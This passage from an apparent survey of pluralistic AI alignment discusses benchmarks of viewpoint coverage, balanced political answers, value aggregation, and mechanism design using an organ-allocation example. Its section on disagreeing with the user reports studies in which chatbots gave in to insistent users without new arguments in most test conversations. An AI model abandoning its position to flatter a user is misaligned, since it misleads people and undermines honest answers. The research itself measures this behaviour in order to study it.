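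Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The threshold for agreement affects which views the chatbot presents. Suppose again that only 10 of the thirty really want to go by waiting time and the other 20 want the sickest patient to go first. If a view needs 15% support to count as reasonable, the chatbot will present life-years and sickness but not waiting time. A very low threshold creates the opposite problem, false balance, where a fringe claim looks as well supported as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has.

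Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting how a population would answer a survey. If the model's answers decide cases, however, it amounts to a random dictatorship, with a new person drawn for each case. Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control.

### How well language models represent divided opinion

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured the first form with 1,208 Americans, 60 questions and eight models. For each of three questions, a participant wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented it, and voted on other people's statements. The researchers used the votes to sort participants into opinion groups, much as Polis does. They counted a group's view as covered if its members gave the answer an average rating of at least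 4. A model's score on a question is

$$\frac{\text{number of views the answer covers}}{\text{number of views the researchers found}}$$

Participants expressed six views on a question about gun control. An answer covering only two of those views would score 0.33, even though about two thirds of participants held one of the two.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. A model that covered exactly one view per question would have scored 0.169. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score to only 0.687.

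The models do not seem to have served the majority and neglected everyone else. In a second version of the score, which weights each view by the number of people who hold it, covering only the largest group's view would have scored 0.524, and just one of the eight models beat that. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups may give more varied ratings, because people who share a view can still disagree about whether an answer represents it.

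Those models date from 2024 and 2025. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested some newer models, which now have successors too. They asked 7,434 Americans where they stood on disputed issues such as abortion and immigration, then had them rate AI answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The study included each model's ordinary answers, one-sided answers written by GPT 5.4, and balanced answers with a short paragraph for each side. The table shows average approval across 20 issues, where 0 means strong disapproval and 1 strong approval.

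| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

This is the best evidence so far that opposed groups can approve of the same answer, and a simple instruction was enough to produce such an answer. But balance reduced approval more in some cases than in others. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people who object to including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

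The two studies score answers differently. Adding a view can only raise a coverage score, but it can lower the approval of people who reject that view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also set their standard at a rating of 4 out of 5, which corresponds to 0.75 on the approval scale. The balanced answers would on average have missed that standard, although approving of an answer is not the same as feeling represented by it.

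### Several agreements for several groups

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that lets a population settle on several sets of values instead of one. Each participant starts with a weight for each value and a judgement of how well each option serves that value. Each also sets one limit on how far an agreement may depart from their weights and another on how far it may depart from their judgements.

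The program links two participants if the differences between them are smaller than both people's limits. It then works in rounds. In each round, everyone's position moves towards those of the people they are linked to, while a second force pulls it back towards what they originally wanted. The program then checks the links again, dropping some and adding others. Eventually the population separates into groups whose members share one position. That position maximises the group's total utility, where participant $i$'s utility from a proposed set of weights $\omega$ is

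$$u_i(\omega) = -\sum_j \left(\frac{\omega_j - \omega_{ij}}{1 - \omega_{ij}}\right)^2$$

Here $\omega_{ij}$ is the participant's own weight on value $j$, and each person's weights add up to 1. The denominator makes people less flexible about the values they care about most. Someone who gives safety a weight of 0.6 loses four times as much from a given change in that weight as someone who gives it 0.2.

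When rescaled to add up to 1, the weights of the seventy people are 0.67 on life-years and 0.33 on waiting time, and those of the other thirty are the reverse. The distance between the two sets of weights is 0.47. If everybody would accept a distance greater than that, the program forms one group, and a year of waiting is worth 0.76 life-years, as it is under plain averaging. If either side's limit is lower, the program produces two agreements, and each group keeps its original weights. The method therefore identifies who is willing to compromise, but it does not produce a shared agreement for people who are unwilling.

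The procedure also does not guarantee that people stay within their stated limits. The links depend on people's current positions, not where they started, so a series of small moves could carry someone further than they had agreed to go.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on 876 participants in the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation and on 36 countries in the European Values Study, a survey about moral and social attitudes. Nobody in either dataset had said what they would concede, so the researchers gave everyone the same limits, based on the distances between pairs of participants.

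| Limit on differences | Groups in the energy consultation | Groups of European countries |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile of the distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | Not tested, since it would also give 1 |

With the median limit, one of the eight Dutch groups ranked becoming the country's sustainable energy provider first among six policies, and another ranked it last. The two groups of countries differed mainly over religion. The more religious group consisted mostly of Eastern European countries, along with Italy and Portugal, and the other consisted mostly of Western European countries. Each country entered the calculation as a single participant whose weights were its shares of religious and non-religious people, so disagreements within countries were lost before the calculation began.

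Participants' utilities were generally higher than under an earlier method that produces one agreement for everyone. That is a weak test, because smaller groups stay closer to their members' views, and a group of one fits its member perfectly. With the tightest limit, many of the 45 groups had only one member. The number of groups also depends on limits that the researchers chose, so the data don't show how many agreements the Dutch participants would have accepted.

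### Disagreeing with the user

A model that can present many views may still be sycophantic, agreeing with whoever is talking to it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that sycophancy defeats the purpose of pluralism. If a chatbot tells supporters of life-years that they are right and tells supporters of waiting time the same, its answers look diverse taken together, but no user sees an opposing view.

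Under one proposal, a model in conversation should acknowledge that the view it expresses is partial, point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change its position only because of a new argument or new evidence, not because the user insists. Suppose a patient's daughter says that waiting time should obviously come first in allocating organs. A good answer would mention that others would give the organ to whoever gains the most years of life. The chatbot should keep acknowledging that view if she only repeats herself, but it has a reason to reconsider if she points out that survival forecasts are unreliable.

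To test existing models, Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote 198 short conversations in which a user makes a contested claim, gets an answer, and then insists on a stronger version of the claim without adding any argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user in 73.2% of them. Annotators judged 18.4% of its changes of position principled and 49.1% plain capitulation, with the rest in between. GPT-4o, an older model they tested on 100 of the conversations, moved towards the user in 81.4% of those.

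They also combine the three behaviours in one score:

$$\text{score} = \text{average of } S \times G \times R$$

$S$ is 1 if the answer to the insistent user acknowledges its own limits, and $G$ is 1 if it names the conflict; otherwise each is 0. $R$ is 1 if the model holds its position with a justification or revises it on principle, and lower if it gives in. The reported averages are 0.21 for Claude and 0.14 for GPT-4o. But only 11.6% of Claude's second answers acknowledged their limits. If each conversation contributes one such answer, as the design implies, the product of the three cannot average more than 0.116, so Claude's published score doesn't fit the published formula. The simpler counts are therefore safer evidence.

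Even those need some caution, because the user's claim was broadly correct in a third of the conversations, where moving towards the user may have been reasonable, and annotators had instructions to record unclear cases as capitulation. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the study illustrative. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support, reporting that models cover fewer views once a user reveals their own.

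It is harder to decide what counts as a good reason. If the daughter says that her father has been on dialysis for six years, one annotator might hear pressure and another testimony about what waiting means. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that their standard reflects the outlook of the people who wrote it. They suggest reporting separate scores for different standards of evidence, including some that count lived experience as a reason.

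### When only one option can be chosen

All these designs work best when different people can receive different things, or when one output has room for several views. A leaflet about organ allocation can explain both sides, and a chatbot can argue for whichever side a patient wants to explore. The designs are less useful for deciding who receives an organ, because it can go to only one patient.

Someone who approves of a balanced answer about abortion gives nothing up, because the answer doesn't change the law. The approval figures are therefore of limited use to the transplant service. As with a Habermas Machine statement, both groups could approve of a fair summary and still disagree about who should get the organ.

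Some decisions that look indivisible can be split, but this helps only when the groups that disagree are concentrated in different parts. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas if particular groups dominate there. Suppose the transplant service covers two regions with 50 stakeholders each, and 28 of the thirty who prefer waiting time live in the south. If each region votes on its own rule, the south adopts waiting time by 28 to 22 and the north keeps life-years by 48 to 2. That puts 76 people under the rule they prefer, up from 70, although the 22 in the south become a new minority. If the thirty are spread evenly, both regions choose life-years by 35 to 15, and dividing the service changes nothing.

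A system can also divide decisions over time, by taking turns or using another proportional rule. The thirty then decide a share of the cases, but this doesn't work within a single case, because patient B either receives this organ or does not.

Even a system that can serve each person differently needs a default for people who never choose. A chatbot may offer to argue from any point of view, but most users will probably ask their question without choosing one. If it presents both sides by default, someone has decided that there are two sides, what order they come in, and how much space each gets. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the people who judge which views are reasonable determine whose range of opinion a benchmark measures.

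Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, distinguishes diversity in a system's output from authority over how the system works. One case he discusses is a project that trained an image generator to depict inclusive public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The project then used majority voting to turn judgements on several criteria into a single preferred image in each pair. People favoured the new model's images more often than the original model's, but many comparisons ended in a neutral judgement. Mushkani notes that a neutral answer can mean an even trade-off or a disagreement that nobody should force into a choice. He argues that the people affected need the power to contest the categories and the method of combining answers, as well as the images.

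LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion using the principal-agent model from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. An AI system has many principals who want different things, so he thinks the useful question is whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides. He argues that developers can't answer this through technical design alone, and that institutions have to keep managing the conflict.

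The transplant service could follow this advice by letting its stakeholders choose the jury, the threshold for a reasonable view and the chatbot's default. But they would need a procedure for making those choices. If they used a majority vote, the seventy could fill the jury with people who agree with them.

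## Why participatory machine learning has studied elicitation more than conflict

Stakeholders in real projects rarely argue over who should pick a jury or set a default. More often, somebody asks them once what they prefer and then builds the system. In 2023, Feffer and colleagues complained that few papers dealt with genuinely conflicting values, which they called surprising given how much attention elicitation had received.

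They make the claim in their conclusion without a citation, so any support for it must come from their review of earlier work. That review discusses six papers on eliciting preferences for participatory machine learning. Three combine the answers of several people: the food-charity project with its Borda count, the kidney-exchange project, and a 2020 workshop paper on COVID-19 triage. The other three infer a fairness metric from people's choices, and they need no aggregation rule because they assume either one participant or a group that can reach consensus.

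Six papers make a small sample, and the result depends on what counts as addressing a conflict. Half of them combine the answers of people who disagree, which is enough under a loose definition. A stricter one would also require researchers to find out whether the disagreement is about values and to consider what the losing side should get, and probably none of the six meets it. Lee and colleagues came closest in their project with the food charity, but left polarised groups to later work. The triage project moved away from the problem. Its workshop paper included a rule for combining preferences, but the later test on 193 people gave each person a separate recommendation.

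Feffer and colleagues also draw on computational social choice, where researchers had studied for decades how to combine opposed preferences. They therefore criticize participatory machine learning for having borrowed little of that work.

### What eighty projects asked

Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) provide the largest body of evidence about practice in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, a successor to their 2021 study. They analysed 80 papers that describe using participatory techniques to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 of the researchers and practitioners who wrote them.

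| What happened in the project | Number of projects |
|---|---|
| Researchers elicited preferences or values, for example by survey, interview or role play | 68 of 80 |
| Researchers who did so engaged stakeholders only once | 57 of 68 |
| Stakeholders helped to shape the user interface | 80 of 80 |
| Stakeholders had a say in the model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 of 80 |
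| Stakeholders could rule out AI as a solution | 0 of 80 |
| Project leads chose the participants | 74 of 80 |
| Community stakeholders took part from beginning to end | 3 of 80 |

This supports the claim only indirectly, because Delgado and colleagues did not record how often participants disagreed, whether values were the cause, or how anyone settled the disagreements. A team that consulted twenty people once, found them divided and analyzed the division in its paper would appear in the same rows as a team that never noticed any disagreement. "Elicitation" also has a broader meaning here than in the work on preference vectors. It includes interviews about how a robot should behave, even if nobody fits a model to the answers.

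The figures suggest that few projects could have recognised a conflict of values if they had one. A team needs follow-up questions to tell such a conflict apart from carelessness, false beliefs or self-interest, and 57 of the 68 projects never went back to ask any. Repeating a question within one session mainly catches inconsistency. None of the 80 projects brought stakeholders in early to reflect on the participatory process and their own role in it. Without that discussion, a group that distrusted majority votes could not have said so before the vote.

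A direct test would require rereading the same papers to record whether participants disagreed, whether the researchers checked why, and who or what decided the outcome. *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML* (Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues, 2023), a survey from the same year, reviewed the literature, compared several methods and proposed ten axes for evaluating participation by non-technical stakeholders. It describes the step from structured preference elicitation to participatory design as a "leap" that needs critical examination. That fits the complaint about elicitation, but standards for judging participation cannot be used to count how many projects faced a conflict.

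### One method for combining value systems

Researchers in the neighbouring field of value inference divide their task into identifying the values that matter in a situation, estimating how each person ranks them (as Liscio and colleagues did for the Dutch energy consultation) and combining the rankings. In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) report significant research on the first two steps but call the third "mostly overlooked". They knew of only one published method for the third, by Lera-Leri and colleagues.

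That method belongs to a family of rules that look for the collective value system $v$ closest to everyone's own:

$$\arg\min_{v}\left(\sum_i d(v, v_i)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two value systems, $v_i$ is person $i$'s value system, and $p$ is a number that is at least 1. If the seventy think a year of waiting is worth 0.5 life-years and the thirty think it is worth 2, setting $p$ to 1 gives the median, 0.5, and setting it to 2 gives the mean, 0.95. As $p$ grows without limit, only the distance to the furthest person matters, and the result approaches 1.25, halfway between the groups. The method doesn't specify $p$, and the seventy would want it to be 1 while the thirty would want it as large as possible.

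Abia and colleagues are cautious about using such rules when people interpret the same value in opposite ways, as when security means owning a gun to some people and strict gun control to others. A blend of the two may match nobody's view. In another version of the paper, *Finding Our Moral Values* (2025), they suggest reconciling opposed views before aggregating them, or sorting people into clusters with a separate result for each. The first suggestion leaves the hardest part, reconciling the views, to some earlier process. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues later took up something like the second.

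"Mostly overlooked" therefore fairly describes value inference up to 2025, but it is not a finding about participatory machine learning. It also does not cover ordinary preference aggregation, which economists were studying long before either field existed.

### How disagreement drops out of the data

Every explanation for the neglect of conflict includes a claim about how researchers work and a claim that working this way has led them to write so little about conflict. There is often good evidence for the first claim, but the second is usually conjecture.

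In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) collect evidence that developers lose disagreement by recruiting similar annotators, resolving differences by majority vote or averaging, and publishing only the final labels. Fazelpour and Fleisher call this "perspectival homogenization", which happens when some part of a system's development unjustifiably excludes or weakens relevant disagreement.

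Publishing only final labels is the clearest example of a practice that leads researchers to neglect conflict. If a dataset records that a comment is toxic, but not that two of the five annotators thought otherwise, later researchers cannot study the disagreement. This explains the neglect well for large annotation projects, but less well for interviews and workshops, where researchers hear the disagreement themselves.

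Methods built for a single participant, like the three on fairness metrics, have a more innocent explanation. Researchers cannot combine people's preferences until they can measure them, so elicitation may have come first. Elicitation is also easier to evaluate. A researcher can fit a model to forty of a person's answers and check how well it predicts the next ten, but has no comparable way to check whether a settlement between the seventy and the thirty is fair. That would make elicitation papers easier to write and review. Both explanations are conjecture, although the later growth of work on aggregation fits the first.

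The division of labour within teams may be another reason. In several projects, specialists in human-computer interaction acted as intermediaries between the participants and the people building the algorithm. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees said of the participants, "I hardly got to talk to them at all". Someone with so little contact might see a dispute between participants only as two clusters of weights.

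### Questions that nobody asks and people whom nobody invites

A project can also avoid conflict by restricting what participants discuss. People are more likely to clash over values when discussing a system's goals than when discussing its screen layout. Only eight of the 80 projects let participants influence the model or its objective. Interviewees said that stakeholders could often discuss how an organisation would deploy AI, but not whether it should.

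Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, describe the same arrangement in standard work on allocating resources, where the designer sets the objective and participants report which items they want. A transplant service could decide by itself that life-years come first, then ask patients which hospital they prefer. Its records would contain 100 sets of preferences but would not show that 30 people object to the rule.

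This explanation has the strongest support. Delgado and colleagues document the practice, and stakeholders are unlikely to reveal a conflict over objectives when they are asked about something else. It is less certain why companies do this. They may fear an argument, or their managers may have fixed the objective months before anyone thought of inviting stakeholders.

Recruitment could have a similar effect. In 47 of the 80 projects, leads recruited people who were at hand or who volunteered. One interviewee described the approach as "just talk to some of your friends". Another admitted that their team had started with people who were easy to contact and left out those it most hoped to benefit. Some projects had teachers stand in for children, or actors for patients. An actor can voice a patient's objection but has little reason to hold out, because the actor isn't the one who needs a transplant.

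Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, looked at recruitment in 37 projects and interviewed five researchers. Researchers usually recruited participants for their own projects, and they left many details undocumented, so it is hard to tell who was missing. The study is not fully independent confirmation because it took cases from earlier reviews, including the one by Delgado and colleagues.

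If 30% of a large population favours waiting time, a random group of ten will miss that view only about 3% of the time. If the service instead recruits ten acquaintances of its surgeons, and only 5% of that circle favours waiting time, the group will miss it about 60% of the time. But an open call can have the opposite effect by attracting the people with the strongest opinions. Neither review measured how recruitment affected the amount of disagreement, so the link between convenient recruitment and apparent agreement remains conjecture.

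### Deadlines, careers and sponsors

The academics whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed described pressure to publish quickly, find money for students and earn tenure. Some had to fit a project into one semester. In industry, participation had to serve targets set by senior management. One interviewee conceded that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because token participation can exploit people or displace something more meaningful.

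Lack of time is a good explanation for why so many teams consulted people only once. It probably also discourages work on conflict, since a team can record opposing preferences in an afternoon but may need months to learn the reasons for them. Preferences can also change in the meantime. An interviewee who had built a resource allocation system said that many participants' priorities changed during the elicitation, and compared modelling them to hitting a moving target. A two-hour project might therefore record a conflict that would have faded, or end before one appeared.

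These accounts are first-hand, but only 12 of the 23 people Delgado and colleagues approached agreed to be interviewed. The interviews centred on motives, participants' roles and practical difficulties. They show that deadlines restrict participation in general, but not how much deadlines hold back the study of conflicting values.

A less flattering explanation is that sponsors benefit when everyone seems to agree. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) cites Sloane and colleagues for the charge of "participation-washing" and Birhane and colleagues for concerns about the co-optation of participatory work. Kim and colleagues summarise the charge of participation-washing as designers gaining at participants' expense and manufacturing consent for decisions they made undemocratically. An organisation that wanted evidence of public support would have little reason to look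 for dissent.

Some of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees had to include a project's funders among the stakeholders, or add groups to suit the needs of the business. Sponsors evidently do influence who takes part, but that they want to hide disagreement is conjecture. None of this shows a sponsor concealing a conflict, and at least one company's project is evidence against it, since the public release of CoVal kept its contradictory criteria.

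### The pull towards harmony

Disagreement can also go unspoken in a workshop. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, write that participatory design often involves "a push toward harmony and consensus", which can unintentionally silence important disagreements. They base this on earlier design research, not on workshops they observed. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) similarly warns that some stakeholders may fall silent, or be silenced by others, during a design process.

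Fazelpour and Fleisher cite psychological research in which members of socially similar groups kept dissent to themselves to show that they belonged, sometimes when the group only appeared to agree. If a project recruits through friends, its participants may therefore be both more alike and less willing to object. This explanation is plausible, but it combines findings from different settings, and nobody in these sources traced it in a machine-learning project.

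In an experiment, Han and Martelaro asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, one group reflected on their own work, a second read steps for thinking about conflict between stakeholders, and a third received objections from an AI agent that presented stakeholders' points of view. All the students then revised their drafts.

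Students in both conflict groups reported reconsidering more, and made more improvements, than those who reflected alone. Students who worked with the agent generated more new ideas and discarded more old ones than those who had the written steps. Designers may therefore overlook conflict partly because nothing in their task prompts them to think about it, which is easier to fix than a shortage of time or a reluctant sponsor. Because no residents or city staff took part, the experiment could not show whether real stakeholders hold back in a workshop. A team that relied on generated objections would have the same problem as one that used actors.

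### Older work that started from conflict

The complaint by Feffer and colleagues would be wrong about participatory design as a whole. Designers who practice value-sensitive design, which dates from the 1990s, aim to consider the values of everyone a technology affects, including people who never use it. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* describes one of its tools, the value scenario, introduced in 2007. Participants discuss a detailed story about a proposed system in use, partly to uncover "value tensions". A transplant service might write about a man of seventy who has waited eight years and sees an organ go to a woman of twenty-five who joined the list last week. The story would show the conflict between life-years and waiting time before anyone had designed an algorithm.

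Agonistic design goes further and aims to preserve conflict. It builds on agonistic pluralism, a political theory associated with Chantal Mouffe, in which opponents accept each other's right to take part but don't expect to reconcile their values. Han and Martelaro describe a related approach, adversarial design, as creating "spaces of confrontation" where people challenge the assumptions behind a system.

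In such a workshop, organizers might show the thirty a prototype that has just given the organ to patient A, explain the reasons for the decision, and ask them to argue against it. They might object to the weight on waiting time, or to using a single score to decide at all. The seventy would have to defend the prototype to them in person. The workshop would succeed even if neither side persuaded the other, because the service would know which objections it was overriding and who held them.

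Robertson and Salehi brought this tradition into participatory machine learning in 2020. They expected school assignment in San Francisco to stay contentious even if participation improved, and wrote that richer forms of participation should "recognize and accommodate conflicts". Citing Mouffe and the philosopher Nancy Fraser, they argued that designers should consider historical patterns of power and exclusion. They also wanted software that lets families as well as officials explore what a policy would do.

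So conflict was a subject in this literature before 2023, and machine-learning researchers could have read about it. Few built on it, probably because agonistic design, unlike social choice theory, does not supply a decision rule, though this explanation is also conjecture. Even with a detailed account of why thirty people are angry, someone would still have to decide about patients A and B.

### The epistemic case for disagreement

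Much recent writing defends disagreement because it helps people find things out, a different reason from fairness to dissenters. Fazelpour and Fleisher bring together four lines of research on these epistemic benefits.

Research on mixed groups suggests that people from different backgrounds bring different knowledge to a problem, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also prepare more carefully and share more information when they expect others to disagree. These benefits are greatest in complex or uncertain tasks. They may be slight in routine ones, and friction between people who think differently can reduce them.

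Feminist philosophers developed standpoint theory, which holds that marginalised people can come to know things about their circumstances that others miss. They achieve a standpoint by reflecting together on the forces that hold them back and resisting those forces, not just by belonging to a group. Outsiders who join in that work can achieve it too. On this view, a patient from a community that transplant services have long neglected would not automatically have the relevant standpoint, while a nurse who had spent years campaigning with that community might. A project that picks participants only by demographic category could therefore fail to include anyone with that standpoint.

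Argument can improve evidence. Someone who rejects a claim should give the others a reason, and each side has a motive to look for support and examine the opposing case closely. Fazelpour and Fleisher report that groups whose members disagree do better at the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule.

Disagreement can also be higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how far to trust one's own judgment. If thirty equally well-informed people doubt the survival forecasts, the other seventy have some reason to trust those forecasts less. Similarly, if a dataset recorded how often annotators disagreed, developers could be more careful about relying on a system trained on it.

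Fazelpour and Fleisher want developers to take disagreement seriously in tasks with a right answer, such as labelling clinical data or searching for security flaws. They say the value of disagreement does not lie mainly in differences over preferences or values. This is a good correction to the habit of treating dissent as noise.

The case is weaker for those of the thirty who accept the forecasts and still put waiting time first. Once both sides know the facts and have heard each other's reasons, further argument may not improve anyone's predictions. Learning that thirty thoughtful people rank the values differently gives the seventy a reason to doubt their own ranking only if one ranking is correct, and philosophers dispute whether one is. A count of new papers on disagreement would therefore overstate how much researchers have written about conflicting values.

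### How far the claim holds in 2026

The claim is out of date for technical work on AI alignment. The max-min training, distortion bounds, strategy-proof methods and angular mean described in earlier sections all appeared between 2024 and 2026, and all concern people who want different things. Halpern's doctoral dissertation, *New Paradigms in Social Choice* (2025), treats the alignment of language models as a problem close to classical voting, but with complications such as voters who compare only a tiny fraction of the options. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* teaches Arrow's theorem alongside current methods of training language models. Stanford's lecture slides for the same material, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, present every technical choice in learning from preferences as a choice about values.

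Some researchers now show the conflict in the result. In *Selective Preference Aggregation*, the collective ranking can leave two items unordered when people disagree about them, where a standard rule would place one above the other. Applied to the organ survey, this method could leave A and B unordered, which would reflect respondents' views more accurately than a ranking that hides thirty objections. The service would still need another way to choose between them.

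The older emphasis on elicitation persists. *Deliberative Machines*, a University of Waterloo thesis, first presents a system that guides people through reflective conversations and then fits a reward model to each person. The system improves accuracy most when people's values differ, but it is still a method of elicitation. The thesis then turns to finding a fair consensus.

Participatory projects with actual stakeholders probably still study elicitation more than conflict, but the best figures are from 2023 and count conflicts only indirectly. Kim and colleagues' more recent study is about recruitment, so it cannot show whether projects now handle disagreement better. In value inference, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues have added a way to produce several agreements, so the field no longer has only one method.

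The newer technical papers are also limited because their evidence about conflict comes largely from proofs, simulated annotators and old datasets of answers from people who never met. Researchers now have many rules for dividing decisions between groups like the seventy and the thirty, but very few accounts of how a real minority responded after losing under one of them. One such account describes a 412 Food Rescue volunteer who came to trust the charity less.

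## Whether mechanism design can settle a conflict of values

The 412 Food Rescue volunteer whose priorities were outvoted thought the process was fair, but she still disagreed with the staff and trusted the charity less. People use "settle" in at least four ways, and whether the vote settled anything for her depends on which one is meant.

A procedure may produce a decision, so that either patient A or patient B gets the organ. It may produce a decision that the losers accept as legitimate, meaning they think they should go along with it even though they believe it is wrong. It may find a compromise that both sides prefer to deadlock. Or it may end the disagreement, so that the seventy and the thirty come to agree on how to weigh life-years against waiting time.

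Critics say mechanism design can expose a conflict of values but not settle it. Their arguments apply much more to some meanings of "settle" than to others.

### Producing a decision

Every aggregation rule in the earlier sections can choose between A and B, but so can a random draw, so critics object to how mechanisms decide. Their first objection is that mechanisms take preferences as given. In a standard model, each person arrives with a "type", a private fact about what they want, and the rules only have to get them to reveal it. A stakeholder who chose waiting time after misreading the question counts as much as one who has thought about queues and fairness for years. A project can address this by adding information and discussion before the vote, so the objection does not rule out using a mechanism.

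A mechanism also needs a goal, which is harder to supply. *The normative gap* (Hitzig, 2019) examines economists' part in redesigning the algorithm that assigns Boston's children to public schools. Under the old algorithm, if a family ranked a popular school first and missed it, its second choice could already be full, so well-informed parents learned to rank schools tactically. The economists recommended a strategy-proof replacement, and one paper Hitzig cites is subtitled *Strategy-proofness as Equal Access*. That is a reasonable meaning of equal access, since parents no longer needed inside knowledge to fill in the form, but a parent who had campaigned against segregated schools might have meant something quite different.

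Hitzig argues that mechanism design can put an elaborate ideal theory of justice into practice. An ideal theory describes a just society and sets aside much of the injustice in the actual one. The goals built into the design then differ from what policymakers wanted. She warns that this can make it harder to criticise a policy on moral grounds, and can take a political question out of politics.

The transplant service could make the same mistake. Suppose it asks an economist for a fair rule, and she recommends a majority vote between life-years and waiting time because no voter can gain by lying. When the thirty complain that the rule is unfair to people who have waited for years, the service correctly replies that the rule is strategy-proof, but this doesn't address their complaint.

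Hitzig's argument refutes the claim that a mechanism decides neutrally, but it does not show that a mechanism cannot decide. A committee of surgeons would also have to get its goal from somewhere, and would probably be less explicit about it than an economist. A service can narrow the gap between what it means by fairness and the mathematical definition by writing down its meaning first, then checking the result against a few real cases.

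### When two modest aims conflict

Some goals cannot be met together, however carefully the service states them. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen gave an example, now known as the liberal paradox, with two people and one copy of the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. One person, Prude, thinks the book is indecent. The other, Lewd, would enjoy reading it but would get even more enjoyment from the thought of Prude having to read it.

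| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose society leaves each of them free to decide whether to read the book. Between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd's preference decides, so Lewd reading it ranks higher. Between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude's preference decides, so nobody reading it ranks higher. Together, these rankings place Lewd reading the book above Prude reading it. But both of them would rather have Prude read it, since Prude dislikes the book but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it.

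Sen proved that no rule can both give at least two people some private choice and respect unanimous preferences for every possible set of preferences. In some cases, a rule must therefore either override somebody's private choice or pick an outcome that everyone thinks is worse than some alternative.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and others replied that people should be able to trade their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would prefer the result. This works in theory, but someone would have to check that Prude was reading. The paradox arises only when people have preferences about each other's private choices. Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on rules for social choice than on people learning to respect one another's choices, and they cannot learn this from a mechanism that takes their preferences as given.

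The paradox doesn't apply to the choice between patients A and B, since neither patient has a private right to the organ. It applies more closely to chatbots. Some people want a chatbot to refuse erotica to other adults, and a developer who decides whether to count their votes is deciding whether preferences about other people's reading should count. The aggregation rule still produces an answer, but only after someone has taken a position on one of the values in dispute.

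### Accepting a decision one believes is wrong

Stakeholders have a good reason to accept a decision against them if they agreed to the rule that produced it. But people who disagree about values often also disagree about which rule to use, and they need another rule to settle that disagreement.

Suppose the service proposes to draw a stakeholder by lot to decide each disputed case, which would give the thirty 30% of the cases on average. The seventy object that a majority vote would be fairer, so the service draws one person by lot to choose between the two rules. If each of the seventy would choose majority voting and each of the thirty would choose the lottery, the thirty can now expect only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the cases. The seventy then object that the rule itself should be chosen by majority vote. If the service settles that dispute by lot too, the thirty's expected share falls to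 2.7%.

This regress has no natural end, and the example shows that where people stop arguing affects who wins. If a majority vote settles any of these questions, the thirty get nothing.

One way to stop the regress is to ask which rule people would choose if they did not know who they were. The philosopher John Rawls called this the original position. Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that the device does not lead to a single answer. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that a person with an equal chance of becoming anyone would maximise expected utility, and arrived at utilitarianism. Rawls argued that people would protect basic liberties and allow inequalities only if they helped the least advantaged.

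Suppose a life-years rule for allocating organs would give the average patient 5 extra years of life and the worst-placed kind of patient 1, while a waiting-time rule would give them 4 and 2. Harsanyi's reasoning favours the life-years rule, and a principle that puts the worst-placed first favours the waiting-time rule. So the seventy and the thirty could both forget who they are and still disagree much as before. Neuman adds that nobody can really forget, since a wealthy person who tries to reason impartially still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy.

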